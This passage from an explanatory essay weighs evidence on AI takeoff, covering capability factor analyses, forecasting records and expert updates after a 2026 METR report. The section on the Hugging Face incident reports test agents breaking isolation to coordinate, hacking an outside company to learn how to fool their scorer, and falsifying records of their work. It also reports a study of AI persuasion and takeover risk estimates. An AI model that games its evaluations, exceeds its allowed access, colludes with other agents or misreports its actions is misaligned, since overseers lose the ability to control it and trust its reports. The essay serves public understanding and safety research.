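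A doubling could also be close to the most that present methods allow, if Anthropic faces a bottleneck like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' example, where AI could not improve the training stage. METR found no evidence of such a limit at Anthropic, but it might not be visible until the company reaches it.

To be self-sustaining, the acceleration must also continue without more staff or computers, but Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout the year. If growing compute supplied half a year of progress per calendar year, as in the earlier example, the pace would fall from 2 years of progress per calendar year to 1.5 as soon as that growth stopped. Whether it then rose again would depend on how much research each improvement in AI added and how quickly the problems got harder. Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress that would help outsiders estimate this.

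On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor, but that "it may be capable of it in the near future". *Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, reports that he also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. In principle, the company could estimate what each new model adds by comparing how much of this research its staff complete in those two weeks and in the following two. But two weeks is a short time to measure research, and staff would still have the previous model's help.

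## What observed AI systems show about generality, headroom, rivalry and power

The studies of AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI bear mainly on the compounding premise, but existing systems also provide evidence about the other five. Researchers can check whether a model's abilities rise together, how quickly AI has passed human experts, how long one company stays ahead, and what AI systems do with the influence and access they get.

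### One ability or many

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he suggested that a single general ability, *g*, explained this. His idea led to factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would reproduce most of the pattern in many people's scores on many tests. If people who are good at arithmetic are nearly always good at vocabulary and puzzles too, one number per person predicts most of the scores.

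Analysts usually report the share of the variation in scores that the largest factor accounts for. In a simple version of the method, if every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, that share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With five tests, the share is 20 percent if the scores are uncorrelated, 60 percent if *r* is 0.5 and 92 percent if *r* is 0.9. In people, the largest factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

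Researchers have applied the method to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on 10 tests. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found 90 percent, though from only 19 models and five tests.

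The share was lower when the tests were more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* included tests in which a model operates a computer or interprets video, and the largest component accounted for about half the variation. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. This component was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

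Not every study finds a single dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI.

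A large common factor also does not explain why the scores rise together. If one school teaches every subject well and another teaches every subject badly, marks in French and chemistry will be correlated across their combined pupils, even if the two subjects require quite separate abilities. Similarly, newer AI models have usually had more computing power and better data than older ones, and so beat them at almost everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different tests' rankings of models, but warned that tests covering models from many years tend to show higher correlations.

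Krakauer tried to remove this effect by asking whether each model did better or worse than expected for its release date. The largest factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so the passage of time explains only part of that share. He also argued that the common factor had weakened since companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, but his figure for that period, 64 percent, comes from only four models.

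Krakauer then removed the common factor itself and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. We can learn little from that average, because when five tests contribute about equally to a common factor, what is left over must roughly cancel out, and this alone produces an average of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level were also unusually good at advanced science questions.

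Adjusting for dates does not remove every shared cause. Companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet, and they all want to sell a product that does many things. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately, and scores rise together because developers fund all of that work at once. The large sums that companies now spend on specialised training data suggest the contingent world. But early language models trained only to predict text beat specialised programs at many different language tasks, which suggests the deep world. An unusual new test might help to distinguish the two, but outsiders don't know what the models have already seen in training.

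The cause of an AI's breadth matters more for some risk arguments than for others. Gradual disempowerment requires only the breadth, because a firm can replace its accountants and designers with one AI even if the developers taught it each job separately. A foom requires something closer to the deep world, where one improvement makes an AI better at everything. In the contingent world, an AI that gets better at programming still has to learn persuasion or biology separately.

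Uneven performance is another reason not to rely on a single score. METR estimated that one leading model can complete coding tasks of about three hours 80 percent of the time (its 80 percent horizon), and that Claude Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours. Some gap would exist even if a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, since its 50 percent horizon would then be ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times its 80 percent horizon. If the two models are comparable, the actual gap is more than fivefold, which suggests that some short tasks are surprisingly hard for models and some long ones surprisingly easy. This is compatible with a strong common factor, because a new model can be better than the last at everything and still be far better at some things than at others.

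### The width of the human range

Yudkowsky argued that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people often imagine at opposite ends of a scale of intelligence, would be almost at the same point on a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees. If so, an AI that improved steadily would seem stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range very quickly. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander wrote that he had found this argument convincing, and had thought the evidence supported it, until he saw the data Katja Grace of AI Impacts had collected.

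AI Impacts measured how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. Its figures for board games come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the others come from AI Impacts (2020).

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human beginner | Above the best human | About 49 years |
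| Go | Human beginner | Above the best human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Human beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

The human range in chess is wide. AI Impacts gives Elo ratings of about 800 for a beginner and 2,882 for the highest-rated player on record. Since each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, the record holder would be about a 160,000 to 1 favorite against the beginner. Chess programs gained an average of about 42 points a year as they crossed this range.

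AI has improved much faster in mathematics. In Krakauer's data, models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about 34 percentage points a year. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the test in 2021, a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90. At 34 points a year, AI would go from the student's score to the medallist's in about a year and a half. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), though Epoch AI had corrected the set in between. These problems still have answers that a grader can check, so the scores don't measure the separate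 skill of choosing which questions are worth asking.

The village-idiot picture was wrong about chess and Go but roughly right about competition mathematics. The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the range's width and on how fast AI improves. If chess programs had gained 420 rating points a year instead of 42, they would have crossed the human range in five years. The picture covers only the width, so it can't show that AI will pass human experts quickly. That requires a reason to expect fast progress, such as the compounding premise or the steady rise in computing power and investment.

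The width of the human range depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that equal steps on a measure need not be equal steps in ability. Elo ratings give the odds of beating an opponent, but a player whose chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 percent has not gained one "unit" of skill. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places groups of people on the same scale as AI models, but concedes that this is questionable because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. An AI can therefore pass the best humans at one ability years before it matches ordinary people at another.

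Chess and Go programs have shown that people are far from the limit in those games. Go programs kept improving for at least three years after they passed the best players, and chess programs for about eleven. Nobody has a comparable record for running a company or planning a war, where success depends partly on luck and on what other people do.

### Who is ahead, and for how long

Top AI models now hold their lead for less time than they did in 2023. If one AI project were pulling far ahead of the others, we would instead expect the same developer to stay on top by a growing margin. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that no later model had led for a third as long. OpenAI's o1 came second, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude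 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the rivalry because they compare models, and a company's new model can overtake its own earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.9, in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, in April. Some differences are also too small to measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, only 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, but the uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide.

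Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the gap in ability may be larger than "four months" suggests.

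Hanson expected this, with many teams making advances and learning from one another. However, Epoch AI can rank only the models that companies let it test. A company that wanted to use its best model for its own research might keep it secret, and the public rankings would show a close race while one laboratory was far ahead. METR's work at Anthropic included three unreleased models, and their scores raised METR's estimate of how fast the company was progressing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the agents ran mainly on an internal model that METR could not access.

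The history of lead changes is good evidence against the locality premise for AI as it has developed so far. Secret models weaken this evidence, but they do not show that anyone has a large lead, since several companies may have secret models. Yudkowsky's scenario begins only once an AI can improve itself without much help, so a close race before that point is compatible with one competitor pulling far ahead after it.

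### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Ngo, they attribute much of humanity's power to inherited knowledge and tools rather than better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society can let AI become more capable while limiting the power people give it. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

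*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

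| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 14 |

No individual did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

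The fourth experiment asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the donors gave up their own money. But they gave very little, and many people would be glad to have given it to children in need, so persuading them was much easier than persuading a guard to unlock a door.

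The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually after about ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on how participants responded to a new request for donations four and a half months later. The participants had also agreed to paid conversations, whereas a political campaign would have to find people willing to talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes. AI's greatest advantage may be that it can hold millions of such conversations at once. If so, much of the power would go to whoever controls the AI and the platforms it uses to reach people, at least while the AI does what they ask.

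Companies have also been slow to turn AI's abilities into results. In a presentation on the World Bank's website, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

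Slow adoption is good evidence that intelligence does not automatically turn into economic power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that having gradual effects at first does not make AI an ordinary technology. Electricity also spread slowly, but power stations do not look for ways around their operators' rules. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on work only while people decide what an AI can use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got around some of those limits.

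### The aims of the Hugging Face agents

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills. Each had to break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

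The agents had little need to steal the answers, because they had quickly worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got the codes, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents, and many tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 percent of the records METR examined contained false entries, all apparently small tests.

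This supports a limited version of the goals premise. Highly capable agents pursued an aim that their developers would have rejected, and recognising a rule did not make them follow it. Their behaviour also resembles instrumental convergence, since agents with different tasks all found access, information and concealment useful. But their aim, a passing score on a test, was narrow and far from the kind of power-seeking that Thorstad doubted. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, also reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

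Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought agents might be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months, and then recruit later models to it. She presented this as her personal view. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found that hiding information helped. The attack would be no less dangerous if so, though the agents' motives would be less sinister.

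How common such behaviour is depends on which agents we count. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the message board, though many may not have found it. Of the 533 already active there before the attack, over 90 percent joined in. METR also relied on the agents' written reasoning, and had to use often unreliable AI systems to read most of it.

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. OpenAI could fix the impossible tasks and penalise cheating, which might remove much of the problem in later systems if the agents had simply learned to chase scores. It might also produce agents that cheat only where they expect nobody to look. These agents made little effort to hide from people because they were guarding against an automated scorer,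 so their openness is weak evidence of how a system that expected human investigators would behave.

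## Forecasting records and expert surveys

Some predictions based on these intuitions are now old enough to check. Years before anyone built a large language model, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how AI would develop, and others have since made numerical forecasts. A good record is some reason to trust the thinking behind it, but most of the predictions we can check so far concern much smaller matters than an AI takeover.

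### Scoring the foom debate

The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since. To avoid picking convenient examples, it drew only on the roughly 700-page collection of the debate. It selected claims on which strong evidence had since arrived, mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once. For each claim, it assessed whose view would have made events less surprising. Few of the claims came with probabilities, so the results are judgements rather than calculated scores.

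| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-coded store of knowledge, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
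| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Not much, with the right design | Yes | Unclear |
| How many insights does AI need? | About ten | Many small ones | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

Cyc's staff enter facts by hand in a logical form, so that "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a link between Bob and engineers. Hanson thought Cyc was promising because a system that already knows a lot should find it easier to learn more. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc did not understand the words in its database, which anyone could see by replacing the words with meaningless labels. Today's best AI systems use nothing from Cyc, but they have learned an enormous amount of human knowledge from text. Hanson was therefore wrong about how a machine would get its knowledge, though he may have been right that it would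 need a lot of it.

Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind as clever as a person's, and that one from 1996 might be able to. But the computing used to train AI systems doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the progress depended on this growth. Some commenters thought the post underrated algorithms. One pointed to new models that needed only a tenth as much training to match older models ten times their size. Another argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips.

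These are good reasons to think that algorithms matter, and nobody has ruled out running a human-level mind on an old desktop. But Yudkowsky also expected AI to progress without huge amounts of computing, and anyone who relied on that would have missed the growth in computing used for AI, the most important trend of the following decade.

Commenters most strongly disputed the post's verdict on whether AIs can share what they know. Yudkowsky had argued that if two AIs each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, they would in effect think in different languages. The post replied that nearly everyone now builds one type of neural network, the transformer, and that developers routinely reuse parts of one network in another. They can even average the internal numbers of two versions of the same model and get a working model. One commenter had expected the post to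 agree with Yudkowsky on this point. Averaging generally works only for models that began as copies of one network, and there is no easy way to combine what two separately trained language models know. Another commenter noted that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one.

The commenters have a good case about learned content, but Hanson's claim about methods is stronger and matters more for the locality premise. Once a company publishes a better training method, its rivals can use it even if their AI systems share no learned content. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which indirectly passes on some of that content. Recent models have had only short leads, which is consistent with this kind of sharing.

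The number of insights is harder to judge because neither man defined "insight". The post cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter replied that the main difference was far more computing power, and that the transformer was a very simple idea. Both descriptions could be true, because the models might work at all thanks to a few simple ideas and still improve each year through thousands of engineering details.

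AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge was worth little. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to make quick progress without such knowledge. Language models are much more general, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's view.

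### What Yudkowsky got wrong about generality

Yudkowsky has claimed one success that the post could not confirm. He said that GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had expected, and generalised better across subjects than even the complex designs he had defended against Hanson. By his account, the truth was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. The post reports a search of the collection that did not find the argument about simple designs. Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would be broad, which is a different claim.

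He has also called this a mistake of his own. In September 2021, he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a warning that events can be more extreme than the cautious part of a prediction. That is true, but his premise about generality held up better than his explanation of it. He had expected breadth to come from deep insights into how minds work, but much of it came from training simple networks on more data with more computing power.

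One commenter scored the debate differently from the post, giving Yudkowsky a clear advantage on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, and Hanson a clear advantage on the importance of computing, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This division is useful because it matches the premises, with the debate's record supporting Yudkowsky more on generality and Hanson more on locality.

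### The post's two lessons

The post's author concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but accepted that other readers might call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. The sample is too small to settle this. Of the five clearer verdicts, three favored Hanson and two favored Yudkowsky, but two of Hanson's three were about sharing. Counting those two as one would give each of them two. None of the questions tested whether an AI that could improve itself would take off, because no such AI existed.

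The author's first lesson was that Hanson's rule of relying on concepts with a record of successful prediction had worked well. Hanson used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would become more alike and that advances would spread between competitors. Yudkowsky reasoned about computing from brain sizes and human evolution, and his predictions mostly failed. However, Hanson's rule did not stop him from backing Cyc.

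The second lesson was about track records in general. The author had found it painful to extract clear predictions from so many pages, and advised readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great record without pointing to specific forecasts. A later reviewer of the post went further and compared such predictions with astrology. If people still disagree, after the date has passed, about whether a prediction came true, the prediction may never have been definite.

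### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky made a more definite pair of forecasts in late 2021. They had been arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps, and they looked for an upcoming event they disagreed about. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

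In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth. Christiano had separately given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by then.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but this is only weak evidence that he understands AI better in general. He gave the result a probability of 16 percent and Christiano gave it 8 percent, so it should double a reader's odds in favour of Yudkowsky. A reader who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better understanding of AI should now put the probability that Yudkowsky does at 67 percent. A reader who started at 4 to 1 in favour of Christiano should still favour him by 2 to 1. Moving someone from even odds to more than 100 to 1 would take about seven independent results of this strength.

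If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have been even weaker. Christiano had given that outcome a 92 percent chance and Yudkowsky 84 percent, so a reader who began 50 percent confident in Yudkowsky's view would have ended at about 48 percent.

Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely. A third forecaster who said 50 percent would have beaten Yudkowsky by a larger factor than Yudkowsky beat Christiano. The calculation also assumes that each number followed from its author's general view of AI. But someone could believe in smooth progress and still expect a gold medal by 2025 if the trend was steep enough.

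### Sceptics and concerned experts

People who disagree about AI risk might make faster progress if they agreed in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events over months or a few years. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent.

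The participants spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk. Neither group moved much towards the other's view. Each could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour before worrying about it, and the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress did not produce it. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups.

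This figure is so low partly because the sceptics started with such a low estimate. A sceptic whose estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12 to 1.2 percent, would still be almost 19 points below the concerned group. Among the other top cruxes, the concerned experts cared more about whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while the sceptics cared more about deadly technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power.

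The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer timescale. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40. The sceptics therefore accepted that AI might eventually go very badly. Much of the disagreement was about whether this could happen within decades, and the superforecasters' records are of little use in settling that because they come from questions with much shorter deadlines.

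### Interviews with AI researchers

AI researchers know more than most superforecasters about what current systems can do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Many still doubted that growth would be explosive. Sixteen mentioned technical limits, most often computing power. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

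In 25 interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another prove false. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers agreed that firm believers are more likely to take jobs there. An academic, though, said that raising the subject at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Working close to the technology probably gives people both better information and stronger motives to believe in it, and the interviews can't separate the two effects.

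The sample was far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only 25 (14 percent) took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Someone who has written about intelligence explosions is more likely than most to take them seriously, even if only to criticise them. Depending on the views of the 157 people who did not take part, the share of those invited who saw automated AI research as an urgent risk could be anywhere from 11 to 97 percent.

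The interviews are more useful as a record of what researchers said they would count as evidence. One participant suggested watching for when AI made researchers ten times as productive. About a year later, Anthropic's staff reported a more than tenfold gain in the informal polls that METR distrusted.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes AI progress almost month by month. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measures such as benchmark scores had advanced at only about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress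 would take about 18 months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) refined the group's forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where they preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted 1 from the speedup factor, estimated how long the remainder takes to double, and continued the trend. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, the next three doublings bring the factor to 2, 3 and 5. In August, their estimates of when AI would automate research were only slightly earlier than before.

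Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

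This does not overturn the earlier grade, because AI could be behind the scenario on many benchmarks and ahead of it on how much it helps with AI research. But even people known for expecting an intelligence explosion had expected less acceleration than METR found. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

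How far off these forecasts were depends on which value in METR's range is correct. At the low end, the new pace is 1.3 times the old one, and AI's 80 percent share of the increase would be a factor of 1.24, well within Greenblatt's range.

### The updates of November 2026

METR's report changed several forecasters' minds within days. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the redacted evidence. She argued that a doubled pace is more impressive than it sounds because it means better methods are arriving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, researchers must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to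 nine times. She raised this to about ten because easier discoveries are also running out sooner.

Cotra noted that her result was close to the staff's twelvefold figure. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because each of her steps adds uncertainty.

Lifland and colleagues now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. By this they mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they kept only the simulated histories from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. That result deserves less weight because it depends on histories that were very unlikely under the model, and they had not yet worked out why the model had gone wrong.

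In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. These conclusions, which others had treated as one, are distinct because a company could reach full automation early and then find that each improvement took longer than the last.

Christiano's change of view attracted particular attention because he had long argued for a more gradual takeoff. In an interview published by Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover in that time as closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself.

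In lectures the same month, Christiano said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover about as likely as not (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He added that he knew of no quantitative model or group of similar past cases from which to derive the probability, and that any figure was "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz observed that, except for the timing, Christiano's picture was close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016. The new evidence therefore seems to have changed Christiano's timeline much more than his view of what the danger is.

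Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project were all responding to the same heavily redacted report, so their updates are not independent warnings. If METR's estimate is too high, their forecasts will probably all be wrong in the same direction.

In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. If we take his figure as exactly 50, such an explosion would shift the odds by 2.5 to 1 towards his view. Its absence would shift them by 1.6 to 1 towards Erdil's, which would still leave much of the disagreement in place. The two also disagree about a nearer date, 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control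 a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

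## What standards should govern such arguments

Too few forecasts about AI can be checked yet to show whose general view of it is right. Until more can be, people have to decide how far to trust untested arguments. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this too. Hanson wanted to rely on general concepts that had already worked elsewhere. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would change the causes of progress so much that those concepts might no longer apply.

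### Hanson's rule

An abstraction is a description that leaves out some details to emphasise others. In the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson uses a hammer to show that the right abstraction depends on the purpose. A carpenter judging how hard it will hit needs to know its length and the weight of its head, while a decorator hanging it on a wall needs to know its colour and texture. The decorator may therefore see a hammer and a mask as alike, though the carpenter would find them quite different. Hanson thought AI, farming and industry were alike in the ways that matter for economic growth, though they have little else in common.

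A vetted abstraction is a general concept that has already proved useful in many cases where people could check it. Hanson preferred such concepts because new theories are easy to invent, and distant or future cases give few chances to catch the bad ones. He said that an astronomer who explains huge voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby or try to make it. For the growth of AI, he took his concepts from economics, where researchers had spent decades comparing models of growth with data.

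Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. His rule of relying on tested concepts can therefore fail for the kind of event in dispute, but this doesn't show that another rule would do better. Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have foreseen, without hindsight, what the first self-copying molecule would lead to.

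Several concepts can also pass the same vetting. Yudkowsky gave the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chips might improve with time, with the money companies invest, or with how much thinking engineers do. All three accounts fit the past, but they give different predictions if the engineers are programs that think ten times as fast. Suppose the number of transistors had been doubling every 24 months. If only time or money matters, and budgets stay the same, it will keep doubling at that rate, but if only thinking matters, it will double every 2.4 months.

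A respectable theory may also contain parts that nobody has tested. Some economists model new ideas as combinations of old ones. Taken three at a time, 100 old ideas allow 161,700 combinations and 200 allow about 1.3 million. Yudkowsky pointed out that the economists' results depended only on there being more possible ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that feature would fit the data equally well, so the fit was little evidence about where ideas come from. Hanson replied that he asked only for concepts that researchers had compared with one another and with data, which is a lower standard than proof.

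### Yudkowsky's rule

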